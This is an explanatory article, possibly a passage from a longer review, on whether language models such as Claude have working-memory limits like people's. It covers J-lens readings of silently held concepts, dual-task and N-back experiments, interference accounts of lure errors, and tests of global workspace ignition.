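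### Why six is not comparable with four

The figures of six words across layers and one or two at a single layer may seem close to the human limit of about four chunks, but they aren't comparable to it because they measure different things.

The human figure comes from people trying to remember as much as they can for a test, whereas Claude was only reading. The list experiment therefore measured how many words Claude represents when nothing depends on them, which could be far fewer than it can represent when a task requires it. The count also depends on the cut-off, because counting only the top 10 words at each layer can never give a higher number than counting the top 25. Gurnee and colleagues did find the same general pattern with other cut-offs.

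The measurements also differ in whether the original items are still available. Human capacity is the number of items people can recall or recognise after the originals are removed. The J-lens shows the contents of one token position while the model can still attend to all the earlier text.

The human limit is also unsettled. Cowan calls the nature of capacity limits an important unresolved issue, and Bays, Schneegans and colleagues, in *Representation and computation in visual working memory*, describe continuing debates about how much people can hold and how accurately. Claude's capacity could be put at 25, six, or one or two, depending on the measure, so one of these was likely to fall near whichever human figure a researcher preferred.

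Psychologists usually measure capacity by adding items until performance drops. Researchers could test held concepts the same way, by asking Claude to think about one, two, four or eight unrelated things while copying a sentence, and then to do a task that depends on all of them. A sharp drop in performance after a certain number would be much better evidence of a limit than a count of the words Claude happens to represent while reading.

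### Fruit, farm animals and arithmetic

Gurnee and colleagues began to test this by giving Claude two silent tasks while it copied the sentence about the painting. Claude had to concentrate on citrus fruits and farm animals in one version, and on citrus fruits while working out 3² − 2 in the other.

In the example with two concepts, fruit words and animal words alternated in the J-lens ranking at "ook" in "crookedly", and neither kind appeared at "on". In the example with fruit and arithmetic, the fruit appeared at "ook" and the answer at "on". Claude seemed to represent two concepts at the same token, but a concept and a calculation at different tokens.

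To check whether this was typical, the team took the tokens where one task's content was among the top ten J-lens words and measured how often the other task's content was also in the top ten. Some tokens seem to suit silent content better than others, so even unrelated tasks should overlap somewhat. The team estimated this expected overlap by taking the second task's readings from a different prompt, in which it was the only silent task.

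| Silent tasks | Chance that the second appears where the first does | Expected if they do not affect each other |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| A concept and a calculation | 0.09 | 0.29 |

Two concepts overlapped about as often as expected, so holding one doesn't seem to have prevented holding the other. But a concept and a calculation overlapped less than a third as often as expected.

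The two tasks interfered less when measured over the whole sentence. For each task, the team checked whether its content reached the top five J-lens words anywhere in the copy. Most of these rates fell only slightly when Claude had two silent tasks. The rate for the answer to the calculation fell most, from 95 percent of trials when the calculation was Claude's only silent task to 72 percent when it also had to think about something else. These percentages don't measure Claude's accuracy at arithmetic, because it never had to give the answer. In the remaining trials, Claude may have failed to work out the answer or may have represented it too weakly for the J-lens to rank it highly.

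Gurnee and colleagues conclude that a model can hold two concepts at once with almost no interference, but that a calculation excludes other content from the tokens it occupies and is impaired more than that content when they share the workspace. They suggest that a task's difficulty may determine whether it can share the workspace.

However, the two versions differ in content as well as difficulty, because a calculation brings in numbers and words such as "answer" and "equals". These could push fruit words out of the top ten without weakening Claude's representation of fruit. Measuring the strength of the fruit vectors directly would avoid this problem. It would also help to have Claude think about fruit and the number seven, with nothing to calculate. If both readily appeared at the same tokens, the calculation itself would probably be causing the exclusion.

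### How people manage two tasks

Dehaene and Naccache suggested such a test before these results existed. They expected that holding two concepts would cause interference in a model, as it does in people, whose workspace, on their theory, can attend to only one thing at a time. The results support them only partly, because two concepts hardly interfered with each other and the clear conflict arose with a calculation. They take the findings as signs of a limited capacity but think it is unclear whether the limits resemble human ones.

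When people do two tasks in close succession, the first can delay the second by hundreds of milliseconds, which is one sign of the human bottleneck. Claude cannot spend longer on a difficult token, because every token passes through the same number of layers, but it could postpone one task to a later token. The division of "ook" and "on" between fruit and arithmetic might be an example. The resemblance to the human delay would be stronger if the answer regularly appeared later in the sentence when Claude had two silent tasks than when it had only the calculation.

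Psychologists often study storage and processing together using the operation span task, which Turner and Engle introduced in 1989. A volunteer reads aloud a problem such as "(3 × 4) + 11 = 20?", judges whether it is correct, and then reads a word to remember, such as "bear". After two to six problems, the volunteer has to recall all the words in order. The words are no longer visible by then, and the arithmetic makes them hard to rehearse.

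Claude's tasks were easier in one important way, because the instruction to think about citrus fruits stayed in the prompt. The experiment also had only one level of difficulty and no final test. It is therefore evidence that two kinds of content compete for a place in the J-space, but not that remembering one thing makes Claude worse at another.

### Sentences with sums inside them

A dual-task experiment can also measure a model's answers. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, tested whether adding an arithmetic task changes how models interpret implausible sentences. People under cognitive load tend to rely more on plausibility and less on grammar, so they may take "The cocktail blended the bartender" to mean that the bartender blended the cocktail.

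Emura and Sugawara mixed the words of each sentence with the parts of a sum, as in "The 2 cocktail + blended 3 =", and then asked a yes-no question about the sentence. They compared three conditions:

- The sentence appeared without any sums.
- The sentence contained sums, and the model had to ignore them.
- The sentence contained sums, and the model had to solve them before answering the question.

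The condition with sums to ignore is a useful control because its input is as long and jumbled as the input in the dual task. If accuracy drops equally in both, the messy text is probably the cause rather than the extra work.

The main measure was the gap in accuracy between plausible and implausible sentences:

Δ = accuracy on plausible sentences − accuracy on implausible sentences

If solving sums makes a model rely more on plausibility, Δ should be larger when the model has to solve them than when it can ignore them. A general loss of accuracy would lower both terms and could leave Δ unchanged.

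The team tested seven models, all now well behind the best. For GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, solving the sums reduced accuracy on implausible sentences in four of the six sentence types, although o3-mini and o4-mini still answered nearly all the questions correctly. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3 generally did worse whenever the sentence contained sums, whether or not they had to solve them. In these four models, the jumbled text can account for most of the effect.

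The first three models made the most errors on sentences such as "The chef sent the friend to the gift", where the main words appear in a sensible order and only a small word makes the meaning strange. GPT-4o also often misread sentences such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail". Someone who noticed only "bartender", "blended" and "cocktail" would make the same mistake. Errors were also most frequent when the sums involved 30-digit numbers.

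Emura and Sugawara gave an easier version, with one-digit sums only, to a small group of people:

| Accuracy of human volunteers | No sums | Sums to ignore | Sums to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible sentences | 95% | 88% | 82% |
| Implausible sentences | 92% | 84% | 75% |

Before rounding, the gap was 2.5 percentage points without sums, 3.5 with sums to ignore and 6.4 with sums to solve. The direction matches the results for GPT-4o and the two reasoning models. But only 14 of the 33 volunteers met the inclusion criteria, and the researchers considered the group too small for statistical tests.

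Emura and Sugawara interpret the results as evidence of a mechanism like working memory, in which storage and processing draw on limited resources. Their control makes it unlikely that input length alone explains the shift in the three models that showed it. But a model that solves the sums has to produce their answers before it answers the question, which puts more text between the sentence and the final answer than in the control, especially with 30-digit numbers. Having the model copy out answers supplied in the prompt would add the same amount of text without the arithmetic.

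The analysis also left out trials in which the model got the sums wrong. This ensured that models had not skipped the arithmetic, but it hides any tendency to sacrifice accuracy on one task to protect the other. Dual-task studies with people are designed in large part to measure such trade-offs.

Above all, the sentence stayed in the prompt, so the experiment tests how well models use information they can look up again. Its results support the idea that processing can be limited even when storage is not, but they provide little evidence about how many concepts a model can hold silently.

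### More text without a second task

Longer text can make a task harder by itself, but apparently not in the same way as solving sums. Asami and Sugawara had earlier tested models on longer and shorter sentences. Emura and Sugawara report that the extra length in those tests lowered accuracy on both plausible and implausible sentences. It did not make the models rely more on plausibility, whereas solving sums did so in three of the later models.

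Dehaene and Naccache proposed another approach, which varies the distance between two linked pieces of information. It adapts an experiment in which people or animals learn that one event predicts another. When a gap of a second or two separates the events, people seem to need conscious access to the first event to learn the link. In the version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last, with a varying number of unrelated words between them. For example, a sequence that begins with "violin" always ends with "river".

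In preliminary tests, removing the contents of the J-space made Claude worse at supplying the last word when the two words were further apart, but not when they were adjacent. Attention can reach "violin" in both cases, so the difference suggests that access to the word is not always enough. The J-space may help Claude recognise that the distant word matters, or carry it to where it is needed. But a longer gap also makes the pattern harder to spot, so the test would need a comparison with equally difficult sequences in which the two words are adjacent.

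## Do models make the errors people make on working-memory tests, and for the same reason?

One characteristic mistake people make on working-memory tests is to remember seeing a letter recently but misjudge how long ago. Language models often make the same mistake, which is odd because the whole test stays in their context and they can attend to any letter in it.

The best evidence so far suggests that models make these mistakes mainly because other letters interfere with the decision, not because their attention is too spread out to pick out the right letter. Interference is also a leading explanation of the human mistakes. But the most detailed tests of models' internal workings used only letters, and the models tested were all much smaller than the largest ones.

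### The N-back task

In the N-back task, a person sees a series of letters one at a time and says whether each is the same as the letter N places earlier. In a 2-back test with the letters B, K, F, K, R, F, F, the correct answers are:

| Letter | Letter two places earlier | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| B | None | No match |
| K | None | No match |
| F | B | No match |
| K | K | Match |
| R | F | No match |
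| F | K | No match, although F appeared three places earlier |
| F | R | No match, although F appeared one place earlier |

The last two letters are lures, because each repeats a recent letter at the wrong distance. *The Relationship of Anxiety and Stress With Working Memory Performance* explains that test designers include lures so that people cannot succeed just by noticing that a letter is familiar. People typically respond more slowly and less accurately to lures than to other non-matches, according to *Does Extreme Language Control Training Improve Cognitive Control?*.

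The percentage of correct answers can be misleading. Many tests have 8 matches among 24 letters, so someone who always answers "no match" is right two thirds of the time. Psychologists therefore often use d′ (d-prime), which compares the hit rate, the share of matches a person recognises, with the false-alarm rate, the share of non-matches the person wrongly calls matches:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

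Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area to its left. With a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2, d′ is 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.68. Someone who guesses says "match" equally often to matching and non-matching letters and gets a d′ of 0. Saying "match" more readily raises both rates, so it does not improve d′ by itself.

Psychologists disagree about what the N-back task measures even in people. Scores correlate only weakly with other working-memory tests, such as operation span. However, *A Latent Factor Analysis of Working Memory Measures Using Large-Scale Data* notes that studies combining several tests statistically have found a closer link.

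### A human-like limit in ChatGPT?

In *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, Gong, Wan and Wang (2023) gave the N-back task to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They used 50 sequences of 24 letters at each of three levels, from 1-back to 3-back. The model's d′ fell as N rose and was around 1 at 3-back. They had chosen a d′ of 1 to mark the capacity limit, so they estimated the model's capacity at about three. Human performance also drops markedly at 3-back, and they called the two limits strikingly similar.

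The decline remained when the team told the model after each letter whether its last answer had been right, or asked it to explain its reasoning. In a spatial version, the model tracked an X that moved around a grid made of text characters. It did worse than with letters, but did better on larger grids than on smaller ones. Gong and colleagues suggest that positions on a larger grid may interfere less with one another.

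The figure of three depends on the chosen threshold and did not hold for every model. GPT-4 did far better and stayed well above the threshold at 3-back, but the team did not test it at higher levels because of the cost.

### Did the models understand the task?

Hu and Lewis suspected that some models did badly because they had misunderstood the instructions. They tested GPT-3.5 and seven open-weight models, and had each model name the earlier letter before saying whether it matched. This showed which letter the model had picked. The models fell into three groups:

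| Models | Correct letter at 2-back | Correct letter at 3-back | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weakest | 9–15% | 8–22% | Named the previous letter, as if the task were 1-back |
| Gemma 2 27B and GPT-3.5 | 51–57% | 36–43% | Began correctly, then drifted towards an easier task |
| Qwen 2 72B and Llama 3.1 70B | 81–99% | 84–93% | Mostly kept to the right task |

A person who consistently named the previous letter would seem to have misunderstood the task rather than to have a poor memory. One of the weakest models also failed a practice session modelled on those given to human volunteers. After ten short examples with corrections, it still had not given two correct responses in a row.

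The drift in the middle group has a different cause. A model's earlier answers are part of its input, so a few mistakes can set a pattern that later answers follow. When Hu and Lewis replaced Gemma's earlier answers with ones that were correct for 1-back, the model gave more 1-back answers afterwards, despite its instructions. A low average score can therefore reflect copied mistakes as well as limited memory.

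Llama 3.1 70B, the best model, showed no sharp drop at 3-back. Even at 10-back, it named the correct letter 57 percent of the time, and 72 percent when the prompt included worked examples of all the easier levels. Writing down the earlier letter probably helped, because the model could retrieve it first and compare it afterwards. Even the weakest model improved considerably when prompted to recite all the recent letters at each step, which people would not have time to do between letters.

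### Strong storage, weak control

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, gave six open-weight models a wider set of tests, with 30 versions of the prompts. Besides N-back, these included operation span and a variant called reading span, which replaces the sums with sentences that may or may not make sense. The human figures below are rough estimates from other studies.

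| Test | Accuracy of the six models | Typical human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2-back | 68–89% | 91% |
| 3-back | 67–85% | 75% |
| Operation span | 92–99% | 53% |
| Reading span | 66–98% | 48% |
| Repeating 50 digits | 99–100% | 0% |
| Repeating 15 digits in reverse | 0–83% | 0% |

The models repeated 50 digits almost perfectly, but the digits were still in the prompt, so the models didn't have to remember them as a person would. The digits were just as available when the models did poorly at reversing them. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* reports the same contrast in 15 frontier models, which repeated digits almost perfectly but did very badly when they had to reverse them. Having information in the prompt is evidently not enough when a model has to do more than repeat it.

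de Langis and colleagues also tested how well models ignore distractions. In the flanker task, the test-taker responds to the middle letter of a string such as "BBCBB". When the outer letters called for a different response from the middle one, the models were right only 40 to 60 percent of the time, compared with about 95 percent for people. In a card-sorting task, the test-taker has to work out a sorting rule from feedback and notice when it changes. With instructions like those given to people, the six models sorted 12 to 32 percent of the cards correctly, against about 77 percent for healthy adults.

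People with a larger working memory tend to do better on such tests of control, but the models showed no such link. Written reasoning helped with the flanker task, raising one model's accuracy on the difficult strings from 47 to 91 percent, but made little difference to card sorting. The models are fairly old, and the tests measured only their answers. Still, the pattern suggests that the models' problem is selecting and using information rather than storing it.

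### Two explanations for the same error

Suppose a model doing a 2-back test answers "match" to an F that last appeared three places earlier. This mistake has two main explanations.

On the precision account, the model's attention doesn't separate neighbouring letters sharply enough. It may give the letters two and three places back similar scores and spread its weight over both. The model then partly reads the lure instead of the target, which is the letter N places back.

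According to the interference account, attention finds the target, but the model's activations mix the target's content with that of other recent letters, which leads to the wrong decision.

| | Precision account | Interference account |
|---|---|---|
| Attention during errors | Off the target | On the target |
| Effect of sharpening attention | Large improvement | Little improvement |
| Effect of removing the other letters' content | Smaller than that of sharpening attention | Larger than that of sharpening attention |

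Gong and Zhang (2024) proposed the precision account in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*. They trained very small transformers, mainly with one layer and one attention head, only on N-back. During training, the head's attention became concentrated on the target. At higher N, attention stayed more spread out and accuracy was lower. They measured the spread as entropy, −Σ *a* log *a*, where the *a*'s are the attention weights. Entropy is 0 when all the weight is on one letter and about 1.39 when it is divided equally among four.

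This was only a correlation, so the spread may not have caused the errors. Most versions with more layers or heads were over 95 percent accurate at every level from 1-back to 3-back, although their accuracy still fell slightly as N rose. Gong and Zhang caution against comparing such simple models directly with full language models.

*Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of interference in a varied set of full language models. Like people, the models did worse when they had more items to remember, and their answers were biased towards recent items and influenced by the statistics of the items they had seen. The models represented several items in an overlapping form, and suppressing information about the items' content improved performance, which suggests that the overlap caused some of the errors.

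The team also trained a two-layer transformer that did the tasks perfectly, so the transformer design alone does not explain the errors. But a bias towards recent letters is also consistent with blurred attention. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers have to check where attention goes on the trials a model gets wrong.

### Where attention goes when a model is wrong

Dongyu Gong, who had helped propose the precision account, ran this test two years later in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026). Gong tested 15 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contained three solved sequences and then a test sequence of 24 letters, four of them lures. The prompt always gave the correct answers to earlier letters, so the models could not copy their own earlier mistakes.

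Median d′ fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back. At 2-back, the models accepted a median of 79 percent of lures one place away from the target, but only 4 percent of other non-matches. Misunderstanding the task cannot explain most of these errors, because the answers fitted the correct N better than any other in 76 of the 90 combinations of model and level. The exceptions were all small models at 4-back or above.

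Gong then looked for the attention heads that do the task, using pairs of sequences that differed only in the target letter, so that one contained a match and the other did not. Copying a single head's output from one run into the other showed how much that head affected the answer. One head usually dominated, and at 2-back it accounted for between 16 and 73 percent of the difference between the two runs, depending on the model.

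Misses, in which a model fails to report a match, gave the clearest result. Gong counted attention as on target if the five most important heads attended to the target at least as much as to either neighbour. Attention was off target on a median of only 16 percent of misses at 2-back, 7 percent at 3-back and 8 percent at 4-back. On the other misses, attention was on target, but either the heads' output already favoured the wrong answer, or it favoured the right answer and later layers did not preserve it.

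The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, was an exception. Its attention was off target on 68 percent of misses at 2-back and 51 percent at 3-back. Larger models spread the task over more heads, so we may learn less about how this model works from the five heads that Gong examined. Still, the evidence from attention is weakest in the model closest in size to those in use today.

### Why did attention go to the lures?

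When models wrongly accepted a lure, by contrast, they gave more attention to a neighbouring letter, usually the lure, than to the target in 91 to 96 percent of cases. At first sight, this matches what the precision account predicts.

Gong's explanation is that the heads seem to attend to earlier appearances of the current letter. If the current letter is F, they attend to the earlier F, which is the target when there is a match but is in the wrong place when there is a lure. Failing to attend to the target does not by itself cause an error, because the heads were on target for only about 25 percent of the non-matches that models answered correctly. To reject a lure, a model also has to take into account how far back the matching letter was.

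Models do compute this distance. Gong trained a linear probe on the residual stream at the current letter to tell matches from lures. The probe's score was the probability that it would rank a random match above a random lure, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

| | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own preference for "match" | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Probe at the best layer | 1.00 | 0.98 |
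| Share of wrongly accepted lures that the probe identified as lures | 95% | 86% |

The models' activations therefore usually contained the information needed to reject the lure, even on trials where the models accepted it. Gong calls this a readout bottleneck, because the models compute where the letter was but their answers depend little on that information.

### Sharpening attention and removing distractors

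Gong next altered the models to see what would improve their performance. Dividing a head's scores by a number below 1 before converting them into weights sharpens its attention. For example, if two letters have scores of 4 and 2, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Dividing the scores by 0.67 changes the weights to about 0.95 and 0.05.

To weaken the distractors, Gong averaged a model's activations for each of the 20 letters in the test. The differences between these averages define 19 directions that represent letter identity. Gong then halved the activation along these directions, at every layer, for every earlier letter except the target. This weakened the information about which letters the distractors were but left their positions intact.

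| Intervention | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the three most important heads | +0.05 |
| Flatten the same heads, by dividing their scores by 2 | −0.32 |
| Remove half of the letter identity of all non-target letters | +0.60 |
| Remove the same number of random directions instead | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's letter identity instead | −1.54 |
| Replace the outputs of the ten most important heads with their averages | −0.93 |

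Removing the distractors' content improved d′ in 42 of 43 combinations of model and level. It mainly reduced false alarms, from a median of 23 percent to 9 percent, while the hit rate hardly changed. Disabling the heads seriously hurt performance, but making them more precise barely helped.

A simplified model of the decision helps to explain the difference:

d′ = (S + (1 − α)β) / √((1 − α)²D + Z)

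S is the separation between matches and non-matches that comes from the target. β is the separation that distractors add, and it is negative when lures push non-matches towards "match". D is the variation that distractors add to the decision, Z is the variation from everything else, and α is the fraction of the distractors' content that the intervention removes. If S is 2, β is −0.5, and D and Z are both 1, then d′ is 1.5 / √2, or about 1.06, with nothing removed. Removing half the distractors' content raises d′ to 1.75 / √1.25, or about 1.57.

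Sharpening a head removes only the distractor content that this head lets through. If many heads in many layers each let through a little, sharpening three of them leaves most of that content in place. However, the formula is incomplete, because it predicts that removing all the distractors' content would help most, but in the experiment this helped less than removing half.

The success of removing distractors does not by itself prove the interference account, because Gong had to specify which letter was the target. Blurring all the other letters would also help a model that was attending to a lure, since it would leave less information there. And sharpening attention would not help on lure trials if attention already favoured the lure. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against blurred attention than against every form of attention to the wrong letter. Support for the interference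 account comes from the combined results, especially the misses that occurred with attention on the target and the probe's success on the models' own errors.

Removing distractors also helped more in larger models. In Qwen2.5-14B, it raised d′ at 3-back from 1.60 to 3.38, higher than the model's 2.42 at 2-back with the distractors left in. This partly makes up for the weaker evidence from that model's attention, because removing distractors does not depend on finding the right attention heads.

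### Why a second layer removes the limit

The precision account began with one-layer transformers, so Gong trained 300 of them, 50 at each level from 1-back to 6-back. The models had no residual stream to carry the current letter past the attention layer. Their average d′ fell from 2.67 at 1-back to 2.15 at 6-back.

Such a model has trouble comparing two letters at all. The output of attention is a weighted average, and a simple readout of an average cannot tell whether two things are equal. Suppose the only letters are K, with a value of 0, and R, with a value of 1, and attention gives equal weight to the current letter and the target. The averages are:

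| Current letter and target | Average | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| K and K | 0 | Match |
| R and R | 1 | Match |
| K and R, in either order | 0.5 | No match |

The non-matches lie between the matches, so no single cut-off separates the two. When Gong fixed the trained models' attention on exactly these two positions, d′ fell to about zero, even though the attention was now always in the right place.

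A one-layer model therefore has to make the comparison through attention, by giving the target more or less weight depending on whether it matches. The models that did this most strongly tended to perform best. The way attention divides its weight does limit such a model, since some other ways of computing the weights reduced the decline. But the models' ability to distinguish neighbouring positions did not fall steadily with N and did not predict their errors. So even in the simplest transformers, difficulty telling positions apart was not the main reason for the decline.

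The comparison is much easier with two layers and a residual stream. A head in the first layer finds the letter N places back by its position and copies it into the residual stream at the current letter. The stream then contains both letters, and the second layer can compare them without involving any others. Two-layer models trained this way had a d′ of 6.4 to 7.2 at every level up to 6-back. This solution requires a way to pick out an exact distance, and models whose attention was built to favour nearer letters, or had no information about position, failed at every level.

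The 15 language models had between 6 and 48 layers, more than enough for this solution. Predicting ordinary text seldom requires comparing letters at a fixed distance, which is presumably why the models did not learn it. If so, their limit on this task comes from what they have learned rather than from a fixed number of places in memory.

### Do people fail for the same reason?

Interference theories of human working memory hold that people often make errors even when the items they need are still available. The items compete when they are needed, and the person picks the wrong one or confuses their positions. Gong argues that the models' errors are similar, because the target and its position are available to the model but other letters affect its decision.

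The comparison is only as reliable as the theory of why people make these errors. A person who accepts a lure may have retrieved the wrong letter, or may have retrieved the right one and misused it, and Gong points out that behaviour alone cannot distinguish these cases. Researchers can observe both retrieval and use in a model, but not yet in a person doing the same test. People may also forget some of the letters, whereas a model can look them all up again.

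Other memory tests give mixed results. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make several other human-like errors, such as falsely recognising words closely related to those on a list. They also show the fan effect, in which a fact about something is harder to recognise when there are many other facts about it. These similarities are in behaviour, and the study did not examine their causes inside the models.

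*Unable to Forget* (2025) tested how well models recall current information when similar, older information is also in the text. Each doubling of this interference lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points, in models from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters. The decline did not depend simply on the length of the text. Some kind of interference therefore affects models much larger than those in Gong's experiments, but this study did not test whether the mechanism is the same.

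The direction of interference can also differ between models and people. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that older information disrupted memory for newer information more than the reverse in all 39 models tested. People who learn pairs of items usually show the opposite pattern. Xiong and colleagues found a human-like bias towards recent items on N-back, which is a different task, so a model may resemble people on one memory test and not on another.

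### Larger models and other tasks

No published study appears to have repeated Gong's internal tests on today's leading models. The evidence from model size is conflicting, because removing distractors helped more in larger models but the identified heads mattered less. Gong cautions that the findings about individual heads may not apply to models with more than 14 billion parameters. Models that reason in writing can also list the recent letters and read them back, so a test of their internal memory would have to prevent this.

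Gong's internal tests were also limited to N-back with letters, mostly in a format with one letter and its answer on each line. Researchers have given spatial N-back to models that process pictures, as in *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?* (2026). The same interventions could show whether neighbouring locations interfere in these models as neighbouring letters do. Reversing a list of digits would be another good task to test, because frontier models still fail at it.

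Every letter in an N-back test is also written in the prompt, so the results provide little evidence about held concepts. Researchers could study held concepts by adapting the method of removing distractors. For example, they could have a model silently work out two numbers while copying an unrelated sentence, then ask it for one of them. If weakening the model's representation of the other number improved the answer, that would show that interference also affects information that never appeared in the text.

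## What would show that a model's memory is like a person's?

In the N-back test, people and language models make similar errors on lures, which are letters that repeat a recent one at the wrong distance. As Gong points out, similar errors can arise from different mechanisms, and two representations that give similar decoding results may play different roles in behaviour.

Saying that a model's memory is like a person's can mean that the model behaves like a person on memory tests, that its memory does the same job as a person's, or that its memory works in the same way. Evidence for one of these claims only weakly supports the others.

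The distinction matters most for the claim that Claude has a global workspace. Critics have raised serious objections to this claim, but most concern how closely Claude resembles the brain or what the findings imply about consciousness. They cast much less doubt on the experiments in which researchers swapped one unwritten concept for another and Claude reached a different conclusion.

### Behaviour, function and mechanism

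| Claim | What supports it | What counts against it | Control it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar behaviour | The same changes to a test make both do worse, and both make the same kinds of error | The errors follow different patterns, even if the scores match | A check that both understood the task |
| Similar function | Changing the stored information changes later reasoning and choices in the way the new information implies | The information is present, but changing it has no effect | An equally large change to something unrelated |
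| Similar mechanism | The same interventions help or harm both | An intervention that helps one leaves the other unchanged | A test of rival mechanisms that predict the same behaviour |

How we should interpret even a clear behavioural result depends on the test's construct validity, which is whether it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. One check is whether people who do well on one test of an ability also do well on others. N-back scores correlate only weakly with operation span scores, so n-back's construct validity is doubtful even in people. In models, de Langis and colleagues found no link between memory scores and the ability to ignore distractions, so the same score may reflect different abilities in a model and a person.

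A fair comparison also needs equal conditions. Human volunteers usually get practice and corrections, while some models fail only because they have misunderstood the instructions. A model's training data may also include descriptions of a famous experiment, such as the white bear experiment, and the model may reproduce the result for that reason. New versions of old tests reduce this risk.

The largest difference between the human and model tests is that the model can still attend to the earlier letters. Researchers could remove this difference by leaving the list in front of the human volunteers, or by blocking the model's attention to the earlier letters so that it can use only what it has already computed from them. The first would be easy to try. If people stopped making errors on lures once they could see the list, but models kept making them, the errors would probably have different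 causes in people and models.

Mechanisms are harder to compare because researchers can do things to a model that they cannot do to a person. For example, Gong improved models' N-back performance by weakening their representations of the distracting letters. But researchers can change the test for both, such as by making the distractors less similar to the target. If the same changes helped people and models to a similar degree, that would be some evidence of a shared mechanism.

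### Does Claude show ignition?

Global workspace theory makes predictions about function, such as that many processes can use the same information, and about mechanism. Its most distinctive prediction about mechanism is ignition. According to Dehaene and Naccache, when a person becomes aware of a stimulus, brain activity suddenly amplifies itself about a quarter of a second after the stimulus appears and spreads into a lasting state across many regions. A stimulus too weak to notice produces only a wave of activity in specialised circuits, which soon dies away. At the threshold of awareness, the same stimulus produces the full response only on some trials.

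*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* looks for something similar in its experiment with blended country names, where the input for each blend is

(1 − α) e_B + α e_A

where e_A and e_B represent the two names and α runs from 0 to 1. The activation's position between the two countries at a given layer is

share = (*h* − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / |h_A − h_B|²

Here *h* is the activation for the blend, and h_A and h_B are the activations for the unblended names. The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. If the input is 60 percent A, a layer that preserves the mixture will have a share of about 0.6, while one that has settled on A will have a share close to 1.

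The share followed the mixture in early layers but switched sharply from about layer 38. The J-lens results were consistent with this. A few layers into the model, the J-lens listed a country for unblended inputs but not for ambiguous ones, and by layer 38 it listed one even for the most ambiguous blends. Individual sentences with those blends mostly ended up near one country or the other and seldom in between. This was especially clear in the J-space, where the sharp switch also developed slightly earlier than in the activation as a whole.

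Dehaene and Naccache had written in their first draft that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". After these results came in, they added that the J-space quickly settles on one possibility, but they left the original verdict in place. There are good reasons for their caution:

- The blend varies which country the input represents, whereas experiments on awareness usually vary whether a stimulus is strong enough to be noticed at all. Dehaene and Naccache suggest showing a model an image at increasing contrast. Early layers should respond more and more strongly, while the J-space should switch on at a threshold.
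- In people, an identical stimulus can have either outcome. A transformer computes the same activations every time it processes the same input, so the two outcomes in Claude appeared across different sentences, whose wording may have tipped the balance.
- Ignition in the brain sustains itself and strengthens activity in the circuits that first processed the stimulus. Claude's later layers cannot send anything back to earlier ones.
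- A workspace that is already occupied should keep other contents out. In Claude, a silent calculation seemed to do this, but two silent concepts could appear together.

The switch may not be specific to the workspace either. It shows up in the whole activation, most of which lies outside the J-space, and Gurnee and colleagues cite Janiak and colleagues, who earlier found similarly sharp boundaries in the middle layers of models. Choosing between two readings of a word may just be something middle layers do. The experiment is therefore good evidence of an abrupt decision but only suggestive evidence of ignition. Failing to find ignition would not refute every version of the theory, because in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's version, information can be available to a greater or lesser degree.

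Dehaene and Naccache propose another test that does not depend on ignition. When a sequence such as AAAAB repeats, the final B breaks the local pattern but fits the overall one. The human brain registers the local change even in sleep or coma, but according to the theory it needs conscious access to learn the overall pattern. If the J-space plays the same role in Claude, suppressing it should impair predictions that depend on the overall pattern but not those that depend only on the previous item.

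### Differences that the authors concede

Gurnee and colleagues describe four differences between Claude and the brain that bear directly on memory.

Unlike the brain, a transformer has no feedback loops within a forward pass. It can imitate a loop for a limited time, because ten successive layers can do what a brain circuit does by repeating a step ten times. Dehaene and Naccache add that the brain is active even without outside stimulation, in patterns that sleep and anaesthesia disrupt. They say a transformer has no equivalent because it only responds to input.

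Claude also has almost perfect access to earlier text, whereas a person has already lost some of what was in their workspace a moment ago. A large part of human working memory's function is to keep information available. Claude's J-space may seldom have to do this, so the two may differ in purpose as well as mechanism.

The third difference is that Claude has no clearly separate input processors, or modules, like those the theory describes in the brain. In a commentary that Anthropic invited, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors point out that a language model may instead consist of many circuits that overlap to varying degrees. That would make it less clear what it means to send information to every module.

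Finally, the workspace the team found consists of words, while people can also keep images, sounds and planned movements in mind. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this is because a language model can only produce tokens. If so, models that generate images might develop a visual part of the workspace. But the J-lens can find only words, so Claude's workspace may already have other contents that the lens misses.

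How much these differences matter depends on the claim. Dehaene and Naccache's theory defines conscious processing by its function, so they consider details such as whether the brain has dedicated workspace neurons largely irrelevant to whether a machine can process information consciously. The same details are decisive for the claim that Claude's memory works in the same way as a person's.

### Does the lens find only what it was built to find?

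The consciousness researcher Erik Hoel raises the most fundamental objection in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (2026). To test a theory of consciousness, researchers compare its predictions with what they infer about a person's experience, usually from the person's reports. If the theory says consciousness is just the availability of information for report, the predictions and inferences come from the same source and can never disagree. Hoel calls this strict dependency and argues that it makes a theory unfalsifiable.

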